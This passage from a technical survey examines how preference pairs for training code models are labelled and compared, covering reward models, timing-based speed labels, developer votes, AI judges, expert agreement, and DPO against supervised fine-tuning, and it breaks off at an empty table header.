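| Zeng and colleagues, 7 billion | 96.2 | 95.9 | 80.7 | 65.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 32 billion | 97.9 | 95.0 | 70.6 | 43.2 |

Themis is ahead only on contest repairs and GitHub changes, the two kinds of test pair whose source also supplied its training data. It is slightly behind CodeScaler and Skywork in the first two columns, where scores are so high that they barely distinguish good reward models. The same pipeline labelled both the training and test pairs from GitHub changes. If that pipeline tends to label newer versions as better for reasons unrelated to correctness, Themis would score well by learning the same bias. Only independently labelled test pairs, such as ones labelled by running each project's tests, could show how much of the 13-point lead over CodeScaler is real.

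Still, the last column shows a weakness in pairs built only from short programs labelled by tests. The 32-billion-parameter model by Zeng and colleagues is nearly perfect on planted bugs but does worse than guessing on GitHub changes.

Themis's broader data gave no clear advantage over CodeScaler's on contest problems, even though CodeScaler's released dataset has about 51,000 pairs, a seventh as many. The Themis team had several models write 40 programs per problem in three languages and checked whether a correct one was among the ten with the highest scores. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, and CodeScaler 95.3%. The two also scored about the same on pairs altered to fool a judge, at 73.4% and 73.5%.

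### Labelling DPO pairs with a reward model

A developer can use a reward model to make DPO pairs by sampling several programs per task from the model being trained, scoring them, and marking a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. This works for code that is hard to run and for tasks without tests.

A reward model will rank any two programs, including two that are both wrong. Take the earlier example in which 40% of the sampled programs are correct, and a reward model that orders 92% of mixed pairs correctly, about the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Themis model. If the developer pairs programs at random:

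- Mixed pairs, with one correct program and one wrong: 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%
- Rightly ordered: 48% × 0.92 = 44.2%
- Reversed: 48% × 0.08 = 3.8%
- Tied: 52%

In that example, 69.2% of the pairs made with the imperfect tests were in the right order and 1.9% were reversed. Tests do better partly because they leave out pairs in which both programs pass or both fail. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored programs from a larger sample would narrow the difference. But the reward model's mistakes aren't random, and programs with subtle bugs that it ranks near the top would still end up as the chosen ones.

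There is direct evidence that labelling in this way can work for chat. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on preferences from different reward models. Its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 36.2% to 42.5% with their own reward model and to 38.1% with the older ArmoRM, but fell to 33.4% when the preferences came from GPT-4o scoring each answer separately. They didn't test the trained models on programming. For code, the closest evidence is CodeScaler's success in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps getting scores on new programs instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs.

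A labeller can score well on benchmark pairs and still be bad at training a model. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that explain their choices, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on one benchmark and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and they were equally close on two others. When each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model, that model's average score on tests that included coding kept rising with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. RRM-32B more often chose the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points. On one benchmark, 59.0% of its correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

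The same danger applies to code if surface clues remain in the training pairs. A reward model that has learned to favor tidy comments can score well on pairs with planted bugs and then label the learner's tidiest program as chosen, whether or not it works.

Some teams skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had large models write the pairs, each consisting of an insecure and a secure version of a program, with an explanation of each problem and its repair. This avoids the reward model's errors, but the model being trained learns from other models' programs instead of its own.

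### Whole attempts by software agents

None of these collections pairs whole attempts by software agents, which read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. Themis uses only changes to single files, and Orlanski and colleagues leave repair tasks such as those in SWE-bench to future work. It would be simple to build such pairs by taking two attempts at the same problem report, with one whose final repair passes the hidden tests as the chosen answer and one whose repair fails as the rejected answer.

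The labels would be wrong wherever those hidden tests are wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, stricter tests rejected 19.8% of repairs that had previously passed. At that rate, about a fifth of the pairs would be ties between two wrong repairs, if every failing repair was truly wrong. Locating the fault would also be harder than in a single program. In a failed attempt, the model may find the right file, reproduce the bug and then make one bad edit, but a label on the whole attempt would count all of those steps as bad.

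Reward models could help more here than on short functions, because a repository's tests can take orders of magnitude more compute to run than HumanEval's. However, they would have to judge long attempts on unfamiliar projects, and most existing models already did worse on GitHub changes than on contest code.

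## Labels for speed, style and developers' choices

Most of the pairs described so far are labeled by whether each program works. If both work, that test can't rank them, but a developer may still prefer one because it runs faster, is easier to read or fits better into an existing file. Speed can be measured for a given machine and input, but readability and fit have no measurable right answer, so those labels have to come from people or from a language model that predicts what people would choose.

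### Timing programs that already work

In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) made speed pairs for four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all since superseded. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 384 MBPP problems. The researchers used the problems' tests to separate passing programs from failing ones, then timed the passing ones to compare their speed. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs of a fast and a slow program, pairs of a passing and a failing program, or both.

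Timing the programs is the difficult part. A typical program in these experiments ran for about 0.1 milliseconds, so another process starting up or a change in the processor's clock speed can affect the result more than the code does. Gee and colleagues therefore ran each program 50 times and accepted the measurement if the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean) was at most 0.1. Otherwise they tried again, up to 1,000 times. They repeated the whole procedure in five separate processes and averaged the results.

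The limit should be stricter when the two programs are closer in speed. With a ratio of 0.1, the mean of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.1/√50, or 1.4% of the running time, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 2%. If one program is really 5% faster, a single set of runs puts the pair in the wrong order less than 1% of the time, but if it is only 1% faster, the order is wrong 31% of the time. With a ratio of 0.01, even the 1% difference would almost never be reversed.

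That calculation assumes the runs vary independently. If the machine is busy during all 50 runs of one program, they all come out slow, and adding more runs at that moment doesn't help. Repeating the measurement in separate processes partly protects against this.

*SkelDPO* (Yu, 2026) kept the 50 runs and the five processes but lowered the limit to 0.01. It also leaves out programs whose timing never settles, whereas *Code-Optimise* marks them as failed, so a correct program can end up as the rejected answer. This difference may have affected few programs, since Gee and colleagues describe unsettled timing as unlikely, and their five repeats typically varied by only about 1%.

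SkelDPO also tries to avoid comparing programs with similar speeds. It takes problems from the APPS dataset that have at least ten correct programs, and labels the fastest five efficient and the slowest five inefficient. This doesn't guarantee a large gap in speed between the two groups. When Yu timed 300 correct programs for one problem, most were no more than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest, though a few were three times as fast. If a problem has exactly ten correct programs, the fifth and sixth fastest get opposite labels even if their speeds are nearly the same.

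The reliability of a speed label also depends on the inputs used for timing. A program that checks every pair of items in a list may run faster than a more sophisticated one on five items but much slower on five thousand.

### What SkelDPO adds to the speed pairs

SkelDPO tries to teach a model which parts of a program make it fast. It finds the tokens that all the fast programs for a problem have in common and masks everything else, which leaves an "efficient skeleton". It makes an inefficient skeleton from the slow programs in the same way. Training then combines two DPO losses:

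SkelDPO loss = 0.8 × DPO loss on the programs + 0.2 × DPO loss on the skeletons

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the letter added to a shuffled copy of a string. A model trained without skeletons wrote code that searched the original string again for each letter in the shuffled copy and deleted each match. The SkelDPO model's code added up the character codes of each string and subtracted one total from the other.

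However, the skeletons are a rough indicator of speed. Tokens such as `return` appear in both fast and slow programs, and fast programs that use different algorithms may have little else in common.

The next table shows results on Mercury, a benchmark of 256 LeetCode tasks. "Pairs only" means DPO without the skeleton loss. Beyond@1 scores a program by the share of reference solutions it runs faster than. The ratio is Beyond@1 divided by the percentage of correct programs.

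| Model | Correct, pairs only | Correct, SkelDPO | Beyond@1, pairs only | Beyond@1, SkelDPO | Ratio, pairs only | Ratio, SkelDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 38.3 | 41.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 43.4 | 47.7 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 69.9 | 72.3 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 46.9 | 48.4 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
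| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.3 | 63.3 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

SkelDPO raised both scores for all five models, and Yu takes this as evidence that models learn efficiency from the skeletons. But the higher speed scores may come from solving more tasks. If wrong programs score zero on Beyond@1, the ratio measures how fast the correct programs are, and it averages 0.71 with or without the skeletons. The training data also fit this explanation, since they contain 28,800 pairs of a correct and an incorrect program but only 2,880 speed pairs. The ratio could still hide a small gain in speed, because a model that solves more tasks probably also solves harder ones, on which fast programs may be rarer.

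### Votes from a code editor

For qualities that a timer can't measure, researchers can record what developers choose. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free extension for the editor VS Code that suggests code as a developer types. It shows completions from two models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. Developers who want neither keep typing. In three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

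These votes come from real work in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of the code was the kind of algorithm problem that dominates benchmarks. The votes therefore ranked models differently from the benchmarks. The vote ranking had a correlation of at most 0.10 with three coding benchmarks, compared with 0.62 with the ranking from coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. These correlations are rough because they cover at most ten models.

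Users picked the top completion 86% of the time, even though the extension randomizes the order, so the top one should be better only about half the time. They took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one, so they were not pressing Tab by reflex. But only users who chose the bottom one took longer when the two completions were similar, which suggests that many of the others accepted the top one without comparing it closely with the bottom one.

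Random order protects a ranking of models from position bias, because each model appears on top about equally often, but it doesn't make the individual labels reliable. Suppose some users always take the top completion and the rest always pick the better one. For the top completion to win 86% of votes, 72% of votes would have to come from the first group. Half of those votes would be wrong by chance, so 36% of all pairs would be reversed. Real users don't fall into two such distinct groups, but most of their votes are probably weak evidence of which completion was better.

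*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by keeping only votes for the bottom completion. A user who presses Shift+Tab to choose it has probably looked at both options. These votes make up 14% of the total, so this filter would leave about 1,600 of the 11,604 votes.

The filter has two side effects. It favours cases in which the top completion was visibly poor, so the remaining pairs may be easier than average. It also always puts the preferred answer at the bottom, so a judge or reward model that sees both completions at once could learn to pick the bottom one regardless of content. Showing each pair in both orders prevents that. DPO doesn't have this problem because it computes the probability of each program separately.

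### Votes on running programs

A developer who reads two completions in an editor has to guess what each one will do. *BigCodeArena* runs the programs so people can compare the results before they vote. This matters most for web pages, games and diagrams, where people can immediately see a missing button that they might never notice from reading the code.

BigCodeReward, the benchmark built from these votes, contains about 4,700 comparisons. Each includes the instruction, both programs and evidence from running them, such as output, screenshots or error messages. Voters can also declare a tie, which an editor that records only accepted code can't capture. Running the programs removes one kind of error but may introduce another, because voters who see a finished page may reward its appearance and overlook code that will be hard to maintain.

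### What a careful human label costs

Neither platform has verified answers to check votes against, so the votes can't be used to tell how often people are right. In the CodeFavor study described earlier, Liu and colleagues could measure this because they compared developers' judgements with labels they could verify. Those judgements took 7.8 minutes each, about 67 times as long as the median vote in Copilot Arena, although the material was different.

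| Quality | Accuracy of three developers' majority vote | Accuracy of one developer, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 75% |
| Speed | 74.9% | about 67% |
| Security | 59.7% | not meaningful, because most answers were ties |

The last column comes from a simple model in which each developer is right with probability q, so a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Under this model, a majority of nine would judge correctness accurately about 95% of the time, but at roughly $2 per judgement, each pair would cost about $18 instead of $6. For speed labels, timing the code is cheaper and more accurate than asking nine developers.

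Asking more developers doesn't help when most of them overlook the same security weakness. They rate the two programs as equal, and more ratings make that tie more certain. Since a tie earns half a point, the score moves towards 50%.

### How well AI judges predict the votes

An AI judge costs much less than a developer, and it doesn't need to be right about the code if the aim is only to predict developers' choices. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges on about 500 choices in each of three settings: completions from Copilot Arena, edits developers had requested in words, and coding questions from Chatbot Arena. They showed each pair in both orders.

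The table gives the judge with the highest accuracy on pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the swap. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The share of stable verdicts can be calculated from the paper's two accuracy figures, assuming the lower one counts a changed verdict as wrong. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the original user.

| Setting | Best judge | Accuracy on stable verdicts | Share of verdicts that were stable | Human majority |
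|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | Skywork Critic (70 billion parameters) | 56.1% | 57% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 (70 billion) | 67.4% | 36% | 70.0% |

The accuracy column alone can mislead someone choosing a judge. On chat, GPT-5 mini scored 65.6%, slightly below Atla Selene 1, but it kept its verdict on 88% of pairs. General benchmarks were also a poor guide. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but its accuracy on completions was 48.6% when changed verdicts counted as wrong.

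On chat and requested edits, the majority of annotators disagreed with the user about a third of the time, so a judge that matched the user in 90% of cases would predict the user's choice better than other developers can. But the annotators saw only 30 examples per setting, so the true rate behind the 70.0% could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The judges tested are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

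To find out where judges and developers differ, the team had a language model describe how the answers in each pair differed, added criteria from human annotators, and scored every pair on each criterion. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weight of each criterion across the models. Eight criteria had significantly different weights.

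In completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code was logically complete and too little to whether it was explicit and clear, and they undervalued clarity in edits too. In chat, they favoured long explanations, while developers preferred answers that showed knowledge of their problem. One completion task was to count, for each day, the consecutive days just before it when a stock's price was no higher than on that day. The developer accepted a version with a line that explicitly set the first day's answer, but five of the eight judges with a stable verdict preferred a version without that line.

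If these differences are regular, a judge could learn to correct for them. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tried this on BigCodeReward without retraining the judge:

1. On a fifth of the data, the judge predicts each vote and gives its reasons.
2. A language model guesses why the human voted as they did.
3. Another model compares the two sets of reasons and writes general advice, plus separate advice for categories such as web design and games.
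4. On new pairs, the judge uses this advice to choose criteria and compare the programs on each. It discards any criterion on which its verdict changes when the programs swap places, then makes a final decision.

Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 66.3% on 3,785 new pairs. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because ties count as a third possible answer. Most of the gain came from the advice. Adding it to the plain judge gave 64.4%, while the criteria without the advice gave 62.2%, before the swap check. Scoring each program separately against the criteria gave 55.0%, which was worse than using no criteria.

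The voters never confirmed the reasons in step 2, so the advice could help predict their votes without describing what they cared about. It could also lead the judge to repeat voters' mistakes. If voters tend to reward an attractive page with a hidden fault, a judge that predicts their votes well will do the same.

### Whether experts agree with each other

In all of these accuracy figures, a person's choice counts as the right answer, which makes sense only if other people would mostly make the same choice. Mokhova and colleagues tested this with their pairs of Python programs, each meant to differ in one respect: commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions), complexity (how running time and memory grow with the input) or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer program A) to 5 (strongly prefer program B), with no neutral option.

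One pair consists of two versions of a short Fibonacci function, one with few comments and one with many. Three raters gave it 5, 1 and 1. The differences between every two raters are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. The next table gives this average over all the pairs. Two people who rated at random, with all six ratings equally likely, would differ by 35/18, or 1.94 points, on average.

| Quality | Pairs | Average difference between experts |
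|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |
| All | 2,944 | 1.74 |

The experts' ratings of commenting differed about as much as random ratings would. They agreed more on readability, but their ratings still differed about three quarters as much as random ones. This comparison is rough because random raters would use all six ratings equally often, and real experts don't.

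In one pair that the experts disagreed about, both programs find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The shorter one uses repeated subtraction, and the longer one uses division and also computes some extra values. Two experts rated the pair 1, in favour of the short program. The third rated it 3, slightly in favour of the long one, because the short one would be slow on large numbers. A majority vote would label the short program as better, even though timing both on large inputs would favour the long one.

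AI judges can't settle such cases. The study found that Qwen3-Coder-30B was 1.25 points away from the experts on average, while the experts were 1.74 points away from each other. These figures aren't comparable, because the model was measured against the mean of three ratings, which is easier to get close to than a single rating. If the experts had rated at random, a model that always answered 3 would have been only 0.89 points away from their mean.

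The models' choices also conflicted with their stated preferences. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was first asked whether it preferred, say, few comments or many, and then had to choose between two programs. Its choice matched its stated preference in only 25% of cases, whereas guessing would give 50%.

### Which problems more labels would solve

Two experts may label a pair differently because one made a mistake or because they have different preferences. Each of the three experts rated a pair only once, so the ratings can't distinguish these causes. Having each expert rate the same pair again a week later, with the programs in the opposite order, could separate them. A changed answer would point to measurement error. If the experts repeat their own answers and still differ, the disagreement reflects different preferences.

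Collecting more labels reduces random errors, as repeating a timing run does, but not errors that all the labelers share. Ten thousand more votes from the same editor would still be biased toward the top completion, and more developers reading the same code would probably miss the same security flaws. Correcting shared errors requires a different procedure, such as running the programs, showing the completions in both orders, or using a tool that looks for known weaknesses.

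When developers disagree about style, more votes only measure the split more precisely. Suppose that 60% of developers prefer few comments and 40% prefer many. A majority of three raters will favour many comments 35% of the time, so a dataset with three votes per pair would contain many contradictory labels. Reducing that 35% to 5% would take about 65 raters per pair, which would cost about $130 at CodeFavor's rates, and 40% of developers would still disagree with the majority's label.

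The training loss should also depend on why the votes disagree. If each vote becomes a separate pair, DPO's loss is lowest when the gap β·Δc − β·Δr equals log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The model then leans towards few comments without ruling out many. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.4 has the same effect on a single pair that carries the majority's label. Robust DPO with the same ε would treat the minority's votes as mistakes and keep widening the gap, which is appropriate if those votes were slips but not if they reflect differences in taste.

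The money is often better spent finding out what the choice depends on. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who said their choices on all four qualities depended on the requirements of the project or company. A developer writing a throwaway script and one maintaining a bank's payment system can disagree about the same pair and both be right. If the instruction specifies which kind of developer is asking, or just includes a request for few comments, much of the disagreement may disappear, and three raters could be enough.

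## Preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning

A pair takes more work to make than a single good example, because someone also has to find a worse program and be sure it is worse. The extra work is worthwhile only if training on the pair produces a better model than SFT on the chosen program alone. Results from published comparisons conflict on this point.

### Six models trained three ways

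In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same data in three ways: SFT on the chosen programs, DPO on the pairs, and SFT followed by DPO. They set aside 500 APPS problems for testing and built 3,868 pairs from another 4,500. The candidate programs were APPS's human solutions and 30 more per problem generated by three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, so the data were off-policy for all six trained models.

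Each trained model wrote five programs per test problem. The score, Pass@5, is the share of problems that at least one of the five solved, so every score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 500:

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 31 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43 | 48 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 47 | 74 | 55 | 73 |
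| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 89 | 110 | 93 | 110 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 80 | 110 | 91 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 104 | 135 | 127 | 129 |

SFT beat DPO on every model, and adding DPO after SFT never raised the number of problems solved. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the scores were 20.8% before training, 27.0% with SFT, 25.4% with DPO and 25.8% with both. The gap of eight problems between SFT and DPO could easily be chance on one model, but all six results point the same way. These results aren't independent, though, because every model used the same training data and test problems.

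SFT also took less time, averaging 122 minutes on the three largest models, compared with 219 for DPO and 344 for the two combined.

DPO did even worse on security. The share of secure answers from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 70.2% to 86.8% with SFT, but only to 71.9% with DPO. The pairs were made by planting weaknesses in working programs, so the two programs in each pair were probably nearly identical. Penalizing a near-copy of the preferred program had also worked badly in the PLUM and Target-DPO experiments.

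### What the rejected programs were

The correctness result depends on which programs the team used as the rejected examples, and the paper is ambiguous about this. It first says that the team removed every program that failed any of its tests, which left 120,833 correct ones. It then says that a ranking method similar to CodeDPO's picked the highest- and lowest-scoring programs "from all successfully compiled codes".

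The ranking probably included failing programs. If the removal came first, the pass matrix would contain only passes, so every pair would be a tie between two correct programs and DPO could learn nothing about correctness from it. The numbers of pairs are consistent with failing programs being included, since there are 3,868 for correctness but at most 3,392 for speed, complexity or conciseness, all of which need two correct programs per problem.

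Even so, the rejected program would be the worst of 30 or more, and it probably failed most of its tests. A model gains little from learning to avoid such obvious failures, especially when other models wrote them.

### How DPO can reach zero loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely

Yin and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a numerical version of the three-answer case behind RPO. The answers start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. SFT reaches zero loss only when the first answer has a probability of 1, but the DPO loss approaches zero even if the probabilities move towards 0.2, 0 and 0.8. In that case the chosen answer becomes less likely, and the unlabelled third answer gains the probability that the other two lose.

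The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 0.3 to 0.2 and that of the rejected answer from 0.2 to 0.001. Then Δc = log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 and Δr = log(0.001/0.2) = −5.30. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.478, while the SFT loss on the chosen answer rises from 1.20 to 1.61.

The example proves that the DPO loss allows this outcome, but not that training leads to it. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If it could adjust each answer's logit separately, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the third answer's unchanged. With a change of 1 in each direction, the probabilities would become 0.59, 0.05 and 0.36, so the chosen answer would become more likely. Real models can't adjust answers separately,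 because the same weights produce all of them. Lowering the probability of a rejected program also lowers the probability of programs that resemble it, often including the chosen one.

The team measured this on three small models, tracking 500 training examples. SFT made the chosen programs more likely. DPO made every kind of answer they tracked less likely, even when applied after SFT, and rejected answers fell the most. The lost probability moved to whatever answer was already most likely under the model, which earlier researchers called the squeezing effect.

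That hurts only if the answer the model now favours is wrong. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so a model can solve a task more often even as one solution becomes less likely. If the third answer in the example is also correct, a model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 is always right. Yin and colleagues make this argument about speed, where a program faster than the chosen one may exist, but it applies equally to correctness.

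To keep the chosen answer from falling, they propose Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO):

APO loss = α·DPO loss + (1 − α)·SFT loss

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the chosen program. Training therefore relies mostly on SFT while the chosen program is unlikely and shifts to DPO as that program becomes likely. APO tied with SFT on correctness for two models and scored lower for the other four.

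### Speed and conciseness

Yin and colleagues expected DPO to add more where nobody knows the best answer. Their speed results support this only weakly. They counted the test problems for which a model wrote a correct program that ran faster than the reference solution. SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone on four of the six models, by one or two problems each. It lost by one problem on Llama and by 13 on Magicoder, so SFT alone led 384 to 376 in total.

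DPO had a clearer effect on the speed and length of correct programs. The share of correct programs that ran faster than the reference averaged 83.6% after SFT alone and 86.2% after SFT and DPO. The share that were shorter than the reference rose on all six models. Adding DPO after SFT thus seems to make correct programs somewhat faster and shorter, while sometimes reducing how many problems the model solves.

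### SFT on a model's own programs

Two other teams found the opposite ranking on correctness. For PLUM, Zhang and colleagues compared KTO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same passing programs, all written by the learner. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using DPO in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. They sampled eight answers per problem from the learner, tested them on examples collected from sites such as LeetCode, and kept one passing and one failing program for each of about 3,000 problems. The table gives the average pass@1 on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

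| Experiment | Model | Before | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM (KTO) | CodeQwen1.5 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| PLUM | DeepSeek-Coder | 71.8 | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| PLUM | Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 70.9 |
| PLUM | Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| PLUM | OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| PLUM | OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 58.2 | 65.9 |
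| Miao and colleagues (DPO) | CodeQwen1.5 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Miao and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder | 71.7 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Miao and colleagues | CodeLlama | 43.0 | 41.9 | 45.3 |

Preference training improved the average in all nine cases, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowered it in seven. In the results of Miao and colleagues, rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised only one of 12 individual scores and lowered nine, although they write that it improves performance.

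CodeDPO's results lie in between. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on programs from the much stronger DeepSeek-Coder-V2:

| Model | Before | SFT | KTO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.7 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 41.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 60.9 |

SFT alone produced more than half of the total gain on each model. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved five more HumanEval problems after DPO than after SFT (42.1% against 39.0%).

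### Why the comparisons disagree

The source of the chosen programs probably explains most of the disagreement. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues and in CodeDPO, SFT raised the scores of all nine models that learned from programs written by people or stronger models. A stronger model's program can contain the solution to a problem that the model being trained can't yet solve. A model's own passing programs contain little that it can't already write, and if some of them passed the tests despite being wrong, SFT trains the model to repeat their errors.

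Rejected programs follow the opposite pattern, because the model being trained needs to learn to avoid its own mistakes. Miao and colleagues tested this by swapping two models' preference pairs. CodeQwen1.5 averaged 80.0 after DPO on its own pairs and 78.5 on DeepSeek-Coder's. DeepSeek-Coder averaged 74.0 on its own pairs and 71.1 on CodeQwen1.5's, slightly below its average of 71.7 before DPO.

Whether a model has already gone through SFT seems to matter less. CodeDPO raised the average score of the DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B base model by 7.4 points, from 53.5 to 60.9. SFT on a large set of instructions had raised the same base model to 71.2, producing Magicoder-S-DS, and CodeDPO then added 6.6 points. SFT and preference training used different tasks in that case, whereas in the study by Yin and colleagues both stages used the same chosen programs, so the only new material in the DPO stage was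 the rejected programs.

APPS supplied about 21 tests per problem, while PLUM had three to five, all written by GPT-4. The labels in the APPS study were therefore probably more reliable, which should have helped DPO. Labelling errors could explain DPO's poor result in that study only if many of the rejected programs were correct.

The choice of loss explains part of the CodeDPO result. CodeDPO's version of DPO includes an SFT term, so its lead over SFT isn't evidence for plain DPO. KTO, whose standard loss has no SFT term, averaged less than half a point more than SFT across the three models. But an SFT term doesn't guarantee an improvement over SFT, since APO also has one and never beat SFT on correctness.

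The scores also measure different things. PLUM, CodeDPO and Miao and colleagues report pass@1, whereas Yin and colleagues report Pass@5, which rewards variety. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task with each answer, and another has an 80% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The second model scores higher on pass@1 (40% to 30%), but the first scores higher on Pass@5 (83% to 50%). If preference training makes a model more consistent on tasks it can already solve, the benefit will show in pass@1 but may not show in Pass@5.

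None of these experiments varies one factor at a time, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. They suggest that a developer with correct programs from a stronger model should start with SFT, and that a developer with only programs from the model being trained will usually gain more from preference pairs.

### How few tasks lie behind the gains

Many of the differences in this field are no larger than the uncertainty in the benchmarks. For a model that solves a share p of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is

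√(p(1 − p)/164)

The standard error of a HumanEval score is 3.9 percentage points at a score of 50%, 3.1 at 80% and 2.3 at 90%. A score of 80% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%, if HumanEval's problems are treated as a random sample of similar problems. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that the standard error does not include.

Two models tested on the same problems can be compared more precisely, but only if the results for each problem are available. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, DPO raised CodeQwen1.5's HumanEval score from 82.9% to 87.8%, or from 136 problems solved to 144. The trained model could have reached that total by solving eight new problems and losing none, or by solving 14 new ones and losing six. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 12% of the time in the second.

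Relative gains can make small changes look large. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced Step-KTOder, reports an 11.5% improvement over KTO on BigCodeBench's hard tasks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. KTO scored 0.061 and Step-KTOder scored 0.068, which correspond to 9 and 10 tasks out of 148. Going from 9 to 10 is an 11.1% gain, and the reported figure is slightly higher because the scores were rounded before dividing. The paper's largest gain on this benchmark, 26.7% over the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, is a rise from 15 tasks to 19.

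Larger benchmarks would make small gains easier to detect. Suppose training changes the result on a tenth of all tasks, improving some and worsening others. A benchmark would then need about 1,000 tasks, six times as many as HumanEval has, for a net gain of two percentage points to equal two standard errors. Averaging HumanEval with HumanEval+ doesn't add tasks, because both use the same problems.

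Agreement across models is better evidence than any single score. Preference training beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning in all nine comparisons in the earlier table. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, preference training would win all nine only once in 512 times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because two models appear in both sets of experiments and several others descend from the same DeepSeek-Coder base, but the result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

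### DPO against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on code usually relies on test results for programs that the model writes during training, rather than on a fixed set of pairs. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) traces this approach to CodeRL (2022), which still trained on programs collected in advance. In 2023, PPOCoder switched to generating programs during training. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that usually needs a second model to estimate future rewards. GRPO, which CodeScaler used, does not need that second model.

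In 2024, Miao and colleagues argued that DPO suits code better than PPO because test-based rewards are too crude. CodeRL, for example, gave a program 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling, so a program with one syntax error got the same reward as a program with ten. But Miao and colleagues used even cruder labels for DPO, marking each program only as passing or failing, and they did not run PPO in their experiments.

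Feng, Xu and colleagues at Qwen made the direct comparison a year later in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The model itself generated the programs used for SFT and DPO. The reward was 0 for a program that failed a test and between 1 and 2 for one that passed them all, with more for faster code. They tested the trained models on Mercury and the 109 tasks of EvalPerf. Each benchmark has its own speed score, where higher is better.

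| Training | Mercury, correct (%) | Mercury, speed | EvalPerf, correct (%) | EvalPerf, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
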